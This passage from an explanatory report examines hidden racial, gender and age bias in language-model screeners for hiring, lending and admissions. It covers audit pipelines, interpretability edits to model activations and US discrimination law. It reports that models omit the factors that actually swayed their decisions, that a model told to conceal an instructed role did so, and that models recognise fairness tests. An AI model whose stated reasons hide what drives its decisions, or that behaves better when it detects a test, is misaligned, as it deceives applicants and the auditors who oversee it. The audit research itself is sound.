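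5. The pipeline corrects for the number of factors. At the usual 5% level, 100 factors with no effect would produce about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of factors, so each of the 100 would have to reach 0.05%. The employer's 2-point gap would fail, because its probability of arising by chance is about 1.7%.
6. Testing stops early if the evidence is already overwhelming, or if a factor has less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Because repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm, the early thresholds are very strict. If the final threshold is 0.05%, a factor tested on half the files must reach about one in a million.

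Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found 52 effects that the models rarely mentioned. The effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Many of the effects overlap, since the pipeline tested six versions of gender in hiring alone.

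It also found factors that earlier audits had not looked for. The open model QwQ-32B accepted applicants 4.0 points more often when their résumés showed Spanish skills that the job didn't require. In lending, three models favoured applications in fluent English over ones with grammatical errors, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Two of the three also favoured formal writing, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. A lender that tested only the effect of names would have missed these preferences, even though errors in English can suggest where an applicant comes from.

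The effect sizes may well be overestimates, because an effect is more likely to pass a strict threshold if chance has made it look larger. Arcuschin and colleagues describe the sizes as lower bounds because the strict thresholds hide borderline effects. A third of the effects also have margins of error that include zero, but this is less worrying than it sounds because the researchers calculated those margins with a method for unrelated groups, which ignores the pairing.

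To check that the pipeline worked, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, by instructing it to apply each bias either secretly or openly. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The planted biases were much cruder than the natural ones. In the secret versions, the model was told to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject another, so the check gives little evidence of whether the pipeline can find effects of 3 points.

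The pipeline can miss real effects, including those of any factor that the first language model fails to propose. When the researchers ran it five times on the same loan applications and the same model, it found a gender effect every time, effects of fluent English and formal writing four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. No two runs found opposite effects for the same factor.

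### What models leave out of their reasons

A model's stated reasons can omit race or gender even when these change its decision, so an employer can't rely on them in place of these tests. Karvonen and Marks gave Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers, details about Meta and told it that the firm could interview only 20 of more than 200 applicants. Its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants. On 63 résumés, the decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but the reasoning never mentioned either one.

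In one pair, the same résumé appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. In its reasoning for both, the model listed about 20 years of IT experience, a degree in electrical engineering and a military background, and criticised the résumé's format. It recommended interviewing Williams because, it said, the skills were transferable, but rejected Baker because the same background might not put him in the top tier. Each explanation seems reasonable by itself, so a manager who read only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

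Some of the 63 decisions may have changed for reasons unrelated to race or gender, in which case there was no such influence for the reasoning to mention. The gap is too large for this to explain all of them. Every prompt also included an anti-bias instruction, which may have discouraged the model from mentioning race.

Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed. They had a language model read the reasoning to check this. Repeating a detail from the file doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. Religion counted as unmentioned even though the model cited it in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

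The exact threshold made little difference, because models tended to cite a factor either often or hardly at all. Only 8% of factors were cited between 20% and 40% of the time. The language model that checked the reasoning for mentions of each factor is a larger source of error. It matched human readers on 84 of 100 samples, and in most of the others it marked a mention where people did not.

In most cases, the models mentioned the factor. For six of the seven models, about 1,900 combinations of factor, task and model did not make the list of effects, 83% because the model cited the factor too often and 17% because the effect was not significant. Some openly cited factors had large effects. Living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points and a willingness to learn by 18, and the models cited these factors every time one of them changed a decision.

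Written reasoning is therefore a useful guide to the factors that a recruiter would be happy to discuss, but a less useful one to race and gender, though models do sometimes mention them. For one version of race in hiring, the pipeline set aside six of the seven models for mentioning it too often. Some of those mentions may have been miscounted, because the language model reading the reasoning tended to overcount references to ethnicity and religion. Even so, Karvonen and Marks found no mentions at all, and that result probably doesn't hold for every model and prompt.

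Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations were the most open. For one version of race in university admissions, 67.5% of them discussed the factor, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. One explanation described an applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name", which is direct evidence that the model had inferred race without being asked. Its explanations of loan decisions sometimes noted an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant, but a factor described this way can still affect a model's answer.

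A model's mention of race in its stated reasons doesn't establish that race changed its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the same bias operates in Grok and GPT-4.1. But their pipeline doesn't measure the effect of factors that a model cites often. Grok often cited race, so the pipeline never tested whether race changed Grok's decisions.

A model can also leave an influence out of its explanations when told to. In a test with political statements, GPT-3.5-turbo agreed 32 points more often than usual when told to answer as a radical Republican, and it mentioned this role in 48% of its explanations. When also told to conceal the role, it never mentioned it, but its agreement rose to 39 points above usual. An employer who buys a screening program may not know what instructions its developer has given the model.

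Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make its stated reasons more complete. QwQ-32B had such training, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which started from the same base model, did not. On the loan applications, each model cited about 97% of the factors that affected its decisions, and each had three effects that it rarely mentioned.

### When a changed decision misleads

Paired tests are the strongest of these methods, but an auditor can misread them if the edits are unrealistic. One loan application came from a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected him for suspected fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but approved him and called his income strong when it described him as African American. Ethnicity may well have affected how Claude interpreted his income, but few real applications would combine that job with that income.

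Language models that write the edits may add their own stereotypes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends having people review a sample of the edited files, or comparing the results with those for résumés that people wrote.

An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. In one test of formal writing, the applicant asked for money to "take a nice vacation, just relax" in the informal version of a loan application. In the formal version, the applicant said the holiday would let their family recharge. Either the formal tone or the mention of a family may have made the model more likely to approve the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues' automatic check rejected 42% of the proposed factors for such reasons, but it did not reject this one.

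The form of the test also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied only the applicants' names and asked for ratings, yes/no decisions or rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. However, being listed first of four raised an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a place.

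A finding of no bias is only as reliable as the test's ability to detect bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran added known gaps to some of the rankings. They estimated an added gap of half a place at 0.48 and a gap of a tenth of a place at 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An employer could check its own audit by adding a known penalty to one group's scores and seeing whether the audit detects it.

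They also came close to reporting a false result. When they reworded the prompt on a subset of applications, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the subset happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The figure was 2% when the applications varied in quality, which hid the comparison. Models may behave better when a test is recognisable than they would in ordinary use, so an audit should include applications that differ in the ways real ones do.

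Test results can also depend on which cue is used. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses, so the choice of cue could change both the size and the direction of the apparent bias. Chen and Xiao wrote two texts for each combination of background and subtlety in their résumés, so their results depend less on any one phrase.

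Even a well-designed pair shows only that the cue changed the decision, not that the protected attribute was the reason. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this for Spanish by giving four models résumés that listed fluent Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French and German had little effect, and Mandarin clearly helped with only one model. This suggests that the models were responding to more than an extra language, perhaps to ethnicity. But Spanish is also more useful to most American employers than French or German. And with only 200 pairs for each language and model, none of the differences was significant after correction.

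The case is stronger when several unrelated cues have effects in the same direction. In the hiring test, different edits changed the applicant's pronouns, changed the first name, or added "male" or "female" to a job title. The significant effects all favoured women. These cues have little in common except gender, so gender is the most likely explanation.

Age is harder to isolate because most cues to age are also facts about experience. The pipeline made applicants seem older by adding jobs from twenty years earlier, and younger by fitting their whole career into three years. The automatic check rejected every pair it sampled, since an employer could reasonably prefer the longer career. The pipeline therefore provides no evidence on whether a model would penalize Washington for her 1994 degree.

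## Evidence from inside the model

A paired test can show that Howard University on a résumé changes a decision, but not whether the model is responding to race, prestige or location. Researchers with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can test this more directly. They can look for the part of the activations that tracks race, neutralise it while the model reads the résumé, and see whether the college still changes the decision.

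### Finding a direction for race

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Gemma 2B, for example, has 18 layers and 2,048 numbers in each list. One can treat each list as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and the step from one point to another as a direction.

To find a direction for race, researchers run inputs about Black people and inputs about white people through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. If the two groups of inputs describe the same situations, most of what they share cancels out. Karvonen and Marks used Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, which repeat each decision for people of different races and genders. They computed one direction for race and another for gender at every layer.

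Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, and that the averages were (2, 9) for inputs about Black people and (8, 1) for inputs about white people. The difference is (−6, 8), which has a length of 10. Dividing by 10 gives a direction of length 1, $\mathbf{u}=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. To find an activation's component along this direction, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The component is 6 for the Black average and −4 for the white one. (Karvonen and Marks also divided each number in the difference by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary widely anyway would count for less.)

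### Probes and interventions

A probe predicts an attribute from a model's activations. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into thousands of features, then looked for those that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. The best single feature had an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. The activations therefore contained some information about race, but this doesn't show that the models used it.

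In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and measure the effect on its output. Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the same feature while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

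Adding a signal shows how a model would respond to it. To find out whether an ordinary decision depends on a signal already present, researchers need to remove it. Removing a signal can give different results from probing for it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from BERT, an early language model. Probes identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, best in BERT's earlier layers, but erasing that information did the most damage in layer 11.

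### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks removed the difference between groups with a method called affine concept editing. For an activation $\mathbf{v}$, the edit is:

$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}-b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is the activation's component along the race direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average components. The edit sets this component to $b$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

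In the example with two numbers, the average components are 6 and −4, so $b$ is 1. Suppose Lakisha Washington's file produces the activation (6, 12), whose component is 6. The edit subtracts five times $\mathbf{u}$ and gives (9, 8). If the same file under a white name produces (12, 4), its component is −4, so the edit adds five times $\mathbf{u}$ and also gives (9, 8). The later layers then receive the same numbers under either name. In a real model, the two versions would also differ slightly in other directions, so the edit would bring them closer without making them identical.

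A simpler method sets the component to zero, but this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from the values a model normally computes. If the component averaged 106 for one group and 96 for the other, setting it to 101 for every input would disturb the model much less than setting it to 0.

### The college experiment

The clearest evidence of proxy use comes from applying this edit in Karvonen and Marks' college experiment. Four open models favoured unnamed applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, by up to about 8 percentage points. The researchers chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing, pairing a historically Black college with a mostly white one in each of two cities, Washington, DC, and Atlanta. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points.

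The drop in the gap suggests that "Howard" and names such as "Lakisha" affect the activations in a similar way, and that this shared effect influenced the decision. The race direction came from scenarios that signalled race through names and had nothing to do with these colleges. If the models had favoured Howard only for another reason, such as associating it with a stronger computing department than Georgetown, neutralising that direction should have made little difference. Karvonen and Marks call this result their strongest evidence that the models were inferring race.

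One of the pairs also differs in gender, because Morehouse is a men's college. This is unlikely to explain the gap, since the same models generally favoured women.

### What else the direction may carry

A direction that separates Black from white names may also include other things the model associates with those names. The feature that Ahsan and Wallace found responded to "African American", cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. It also responded to gestational hypertension, which is more common among Black patients. Removing such a feature could therefore remove medically relevant information as well as a stereotype.

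In the college experiment, the direction might also represent social class or membership of under-represented groups in general. Class is a weak explanation for a gap in favour of Black applicants, as it was in the tests with names. A general preference for under-represented groups would fit the results, but if a model applies that preference because it takes the applicant to be Black, race is still affecting the decision.

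The edit might also close a gap by damaging the model's judgement in general. Removing a random direction instead is one way to check for this. When Belrose and colleagues erased random information from several language models, the models' predictions of text hardly changed, but erasing information about parts of speech made them much worse. Karvonen and Marks have less direct evidence against general damage. In short prompts, where there was little bias to correct, the edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

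### How well the edit works and what it costs

The edit reduced race and gender gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every prompt that Karvonen and Marks tested, and usually to less than 1. It worked when prompts included details about Meta or General Motors, and when they told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The table shows the edit's effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the share of applicants accepted under the more realistic prompts.

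| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The change in acceptance rates may matter more to an employer. Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points after the edit, while Mistral's fell by 6.8 points.

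Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. The largest average gaps they report are about 12 points, so raising white applicants to the acceptance rate of Black applicants would increase the overall rate by at most 6 points. Raising men to the rate of women would add at most another 6. The edit must also have made the model more likely to accept applicants in general. An employer using the edited model would need to check how many people it accepts, as well as whether it treats the groups equally.

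### A race signal that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea in an earlier experiment, described in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B short profiles of imaginary university and job applicants whose names signalled that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants. Telling it not to discriminate made its hiring bias worse, and several other instructions made it reject everyone.

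The researchers trained a program to find a subspace, a set of directions, that carried race, instead of subtracting averages. For each pair of applicants, the program replaced the part of the first applicant's activation that lay in the subspace with the same part of the second applicant's. It adjusted the subspace until the model's answer matched the answer it would have given if the first applicant had the second applicant's name. On new cases, the answers matched up to 85% of the time for Gemma and 72% for Llama, compared with about half the time for guessing.

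To reduce the bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's race component with the average across all applicants. They measured bias, on a scale from 0 to 50, as the spread in the model's decisions when the same profile was given names from the four groups. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Where they used the subspace | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
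| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5 |
| Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2 |
| Learned from admissions, used for hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 |
| Learned from admissions, profile rewritten as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 |
| Learned from admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 |

The first two rows show reductions of 58% and 38%. In admissions, however, part of the bias reversed. Gemma had accepted white applicants 12 points more often than Black ones, but after the edit it accepted Black applicants 5 points more often.

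The low score for the rewritten profiles is misleading because the model rejected almost everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, replacing the entire activation with an average reduced the bias nearly as much, so targeting the race subspace added little. The transfer from admissions to hiring worked better, but removing random directions still cut the score to 4.0. For Llama, the method reduced admissions bias by 32% but failed in hiring and did not transfer.

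Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately took their directions from scenarios unlike their résumés. Their edit may have transferred better because they used larger models, edited every layer and compared only two races. Another possible reason is that they edited a single race direction at each layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan's subspace for Gemma had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the total. A subspace that large, trained to reproduce decisions on one task, could easily include information about the task as well as race. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

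### Equal decisions with unequal activations

Two studies from 2026 found racial differences inside models whose decisions showed no significant gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, one with a Black name and one with a white name, to Gemma 3 12B. The model approved about 27% of each group. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the white name and 10 the Black one. Yet the average difference between the groups' activations grew from layer to layer, then almost disappeared in the last one.

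The researchers then added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. Adding 40 times the difference in certain middle layers turned almost all of the approvals into rejections. Shifting the activations for rejected applicants with Black names towards the white average had much less effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, the intervention worked best on applicants with Black names instead, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't reliably change decisions.

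Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the models have a hidden bias that works in one direction, but the size of the intervention makes this hard to establish. The normal difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so multiplying it by 40 changes the activation far more than a name does. Gemma also rejected 73% of applicants before the intervention, and any large disturbance might push it towards its usual answer. Differences between names of the same race had less effect, but they were also smaller, so the comparison did not use equally large changes.

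In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks expertise. They took the average activation for sentences by self-described experts and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Shifting Gemma 2 9B's activations towards the novice end of this direction lowered its hiring rate from 78% to 53%. On 111 of Karvonen and Marks' résumés, the activations' position along the direction varied with the race and gender suggested by the applicant's name, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

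With so few résumés, a hiring gap of several points could have gone undetected. The direction also measures competence better in some models than in others. In Llama 3 8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise components than accepted ones.

Neither study shows that race changed an ordinary decision. The differences could still be a sign that a gap might appear under another prompt, as it did when Karvonen and Marks added company details. They tried to predict such gaps from race and gender features active in simple prompts. Their early results were suggestive, but they had too few models to draw a conclusion, and the method was inconsistent at predicting which anti-bias instructions would fail.

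Wang and colleagues examined where in the model post-training changes the effect of stated attributes. In Olmo 3 32B, post-training barely changed their effect on hiring in the early layers. By the last layer, it had shifted the contributions of being Black and being female towards hiring, and that of being disabled slightly away from it. These shifts match the direction of the models' decisions, but the files stated each attribute, so the result doesn't show how the models treat indirect cues. None of these 2026 studies repeats Karvonen and Marks' edit on a newer model.

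### What linear erasure can leave behind

Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, a method that gives every group the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible. They proved that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the attribute better than a constant guess.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a direction found by subtracting averages is a special case of LEACE when the activations average zero and vary equally in every direction. Real activations don't usually meet these conditions, so Karvonen and Marks' edit may leave a difference that a linear probe could still detect.

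Even exact linear erasure doesn't guarantee that nonlinear methods can't recover the attribute. Suppose one number in the activations is 0 for all women, 1 for half of the men and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier can't use the number to predict gender. But checking whether the number is 0 identifies everyone's gender correctly. Language models can compute such checks because their layers are not purely linear.

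Erasure can also leave differences among people with the same qualifications. Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have a welding certificate, and that one number inside the model is 10 for applicants with the certificate and 0 for those without it. The number averages 6 for men and 2 for women. To equalise the averages, an edit would have to either flatten the number until it no longer showed who had the certificate, or raise the women's numbers by 4 relative to the men's. In the second case, a man and a woman who both had the certificate would differ by 4.

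*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this conflict and confirms it in models that process chest X-rays and photographs of faces. The paper proposes equalising the averages separately among people with and without the relevant qualification, which requires data on both the qualification and the protected attribute. Karvonen and Marks avoided much of the problem by deriving their directions from scenarios in which race and gender varied independently of the other facts.

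A result from Belrose and colleagues suggests that later training can bring back some of the bias. They erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose slightly, but the gap widened again to 0.158.

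Results on simple tasks may not carry over to complex ones. When Ahsan and Wallace asked a model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. Removing the race feature cut this to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. Removing the feature was less effective on more realistic tasks that used patients' notes.

Employers can use these methods only if they can access the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models, not GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash. An employer using a closed model would have to rely on its developer to make the edit.

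Their edit covers only Black and white applicants and only men and women, and it doesn't address age. It might stop the model from using Howard as a sign of Washington's race, but the model could still use her 1994 degree as a sign of her age. An age direction would be harder to find because ordinary résumés from older and younger applicants also differ in experience, and removing that difference could hide much of what an employer needs to know. Researchers would need to vary age while keeping experience the same, for example by comparing people who started the same career at 22 and at 45.

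## How discrimination law treats proxies and unequal effects

Even if a paired test shows that a screening model rejects Lakisha Washington because of a cue to her race, the rejection may not be unlawful. In the United States, she could claim disparate treatment or disparate impact. For disparate treatment, she would have to show that race was a reason for the decision, which courts usually describe as discriminatory intent. For disparate impact, she would have to show that the screener disadvantages Black applicants as a group without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended. Unintended proxy use fits disparate impact better, but the federal government has been trying to end disparate impact claims since 2025.

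### The disparate impact test

The Supreme Court created the test in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Until 1965, a Duke Power plant in North Carolina employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect that year, the company let Black workers transfer out if they had a high-school diploma or, later, passed two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men and 12% of its Black men had finished high school. White employees who met neither requirement were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

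Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988) extended the test to personal judgement. A bank had passed over Clara Watson, a Black employee, for four promotions, and its supervisors had no formal criteria for choosing. The Court held that employees can challenge the effects of such discretion, partly because the law might otherwise not reach decisions affected by unconscious stereotypes. When a language model is asked whether to interview someone, it is more like those supervisors than like a diploma rule, because nobody can list the criteria it applies.

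Congress wrote the test into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. It has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a gap between groups. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the applicant may challenge the whole process.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
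3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant wins by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. This is another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap.

Washington would probably use the rule about inseparable parts to challenge the screener as a whole, because she could hardly isolate the weight the model gives to Howard University from the weight it gives to her experience. The employer might reply that its prompt, its cut-off score and the manager's final choice are separate practices, and that she must show which one caused the gap.

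### The four-fifths guideline

The usual first measure of a gap is the impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most selected group. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of a disparate impact. If an employer invites 100 of 200 white applicants and 38 of 100 Black applicants to interview, the ratio is:

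$$\frac{38/100}{100/200}=\frac{0.38}{0.50}=0.76$$

This falls below the guideline. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap, and the two measures can disagree:

| White applicants invited | Black applicants invited | Impact ratio | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 38 of 100 | 0.76 | About 5% |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | About 34% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Far below 0.1% |

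The small employer in the second row fails the guideline even though its gap could easily be due to chance, while the large employer in the third row passes with a gap that is almost certainly real and amounts to 500 fewer interviews.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of five percentage points gives a ratio of 0.94 if the rates are 90% and 85%, but 0.67 if they are 15% and 10%. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in favor of white names gives a ratio of about 0.98, because the model accepted almost everyone. Claude 3 Haiku accepted roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of about 0.79. This is the only gender gap in the experiment clearly large enough to approach the guideline, and it disadvantages men.

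Those figures come from identical files under different names, whereas an employer calculates the ratio from its real applicants, who also differ in qualifications. A screener could have a ratio of 0.7 without any proxy use, because one group has less of the relevant experience. Another could penalise a group for its names and still have a ratio of 1, because that group is better qualified. Publishing impact ratios, as New York City's audit law requires, therefore does not show whether an employer's model uses proxies.

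### Business necessity and alternatives

An employer whose screener produces a large gap has to show that the screener selects people who can do the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, states the legal question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). Under the Uniform Guidelines, the employer can answer it by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance, or by showing that a test samples the work itself. Someone who writes a prompt for a general-purpose language model has usually done neither. A prompt that lists only job requirements doesn't establish that the model judges applicants only on those requirements.

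Alternatives are unusually easy to find when the selection tool is a language model. Replacing a written exam can take months, but an employer can try another prompt or model in an afternoon. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, for example, Mistral Small showed a much smaller race gap under the stern legal warning than under the other three instructions. An applicant rejected under one of those three could argue that the warning was a less discriminatory alternative.

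She would still have to show that the alternative served the employer's needs. Changing the prompt can change how many and which applicants a model accepts, so a prompt that narrows the gap might also produce a worse shortlist. She would also need access to the employer's prompt and files, which she would probably get only after filing a lawsuit.

### Age and housing

The federal ban on age discrimination in employment protects people aged 40 and over, but it gives employers an easier defence. In Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), older police officers challenged a pay plan that gave larger percentage raises to officers with less than five years' service. The Supreme Court accepted that workers can bring disparate impact claims over age, but the officers lost because the city had a reasonable purpose, which was to match salaries in nearby forces. An employer needs only a "reasonable factor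 other than age" and doesn't have to consider less discriminatory alternatives.

Washington might not be able to bring an age claim of this kind. In 2019, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states ruled against Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a job that allowed no more than seven years of experience. It held that only existing employees, not outside applicants, can sue over a practice's disparate impact on older people. So if a Chicago employer's model marked Washington down for her 1994 degree, she would need to prove disparate treatment to win under federal law. A federal court in California, however, has let applicants go ahead with an age-based disparate impact claim in Mobley v. Workday.

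That is difficult when the cue is length of service. In Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), a company had dismissed a 62-year-old man shortly before he reached the ten years' service he needed for a pension. The Supreme Court held that years of service and age are distinct, so acting on one is not automatically acting on the other. It left open whether an employer discriminates by age when it uses pension status as a stand-in for age. The difference between these two situations is close to the distinction between a cue and a proxy.

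For housing, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in Inclusive Communities (2015), a dispute over where Texas allocated tax credits for low-income housing. A tenant must show that a specific policy caused a statistical difference between groups, not just that the difference exists. The landlord can then defend the policy as necessary for a valid interest, and the tenant can reply with a less discriminatory alternative.

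| | Job applicants: race or sex | Job applicants: age | Tenants and home buyers | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Title VII | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Fair Housing Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Disparate impact claims | Yes | Courts disagree | Yes | Disputed since 2026 |
| Main defence | Business necessity | Reasonable factor other than age | Necessary for a valid interest | Legitimate business need (under the old rule) |
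| Do alternatives matter? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (under the old rule) |

Mortgage borrowers can also use the Fair Housing Act, so the dispute over credit law matters most for credit cards, car loans and business loans.

### Whether a model can commit disparate treatment

Suppose the employer told its model to ignore race, and the model inferred Washington's race from "Howard" and rejected her because of it. The argument that this is disparate treatment starts with Title VII, which forbids refusing to hire someone "because of" race. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court explained that one standard test of causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes," which is almost exactly what a paired test does. Title VII also covers decisions in which race was only one of several motivating factors.

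The employer is also the one making the decision, whatever tool it uses. If it hired a recruiter who rejected Black applicants against instructions, it would usually be liable for those rejections. It would be odd if it could escape liability by giving the same task to software that behaved the same way.

The argument against disparate treatment liability is that it requires a discriminatory motive. The law can attribute a recruiter's motives to the employer, but it does not recognise motives in a language model, and the only people involved wanted race to play no part. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of a harmful effect on a group, not in spite of it. An employer that uses a model for convenience, knowing it produces a racial gap, might be acting only in spite of that gap.

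Motive in this sense doesn't require hostility. In Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls (1991), a battery manufacturer barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might conceive. The Court called this sex discrimination despite the benign aim. But that policy explicitly singled out women. Washington would have to persuade a court to treat a pattern inside the model as if it were the employer's own rule, because nobody wrote race into the screener.

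US courts have not settled this question. Washington's claim would be stronger if she could show that the model responded to race itself rather than to something else about Howard. Karvonen and Marks' experiment with edited activations offers a possible way to show this. Her claim would also be stronger if the employer had kept using the screener after seeing an audit. Prince and Schwarcz count knowing use of a discriminatory program as intentional discrimination, though an employer could cite Feeney to argue otherwise.

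The same arguments apply to white and male applicants. In Ames v. Ohio (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, the same résumé won an interview under the name Tamika Williams and was rejected under the name Todd Baker. A real white man rejected this way would have as strong a disparate treatment claim as a Black woman would if the results were reversed. Since most newer models favour Black and female names, such claims could become common. It is less clear whether white applicants can bring disparate impact claims over race, or men over sex.

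### Whether the instruction helps the defence

An anti-bias instruction that forbids favouring any group is useful evidence that the employer didn't intend to discriminate. An instruction to help under-represented applicants would instead be evidence that it did.

An anti-bias instruction may also limit damages. In Kolstad v. American Dental Association (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer does not owe punitive damages for a manager's discrimination if the manager acted against the employer's good-faith efforts to follow the law. A court could count the instruction as one such effort. The discrimination would still be illegal, though, and an employer that added the instruction without testing it might struggle to show that its effort was serious.

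The instruction is no defence to a disparate impact claim, which concerns the screener's effects. It could even help the applicant by showing that the employer knew the model might discriminate, which makes a failure to check harder to excuse.

### The federal retreat

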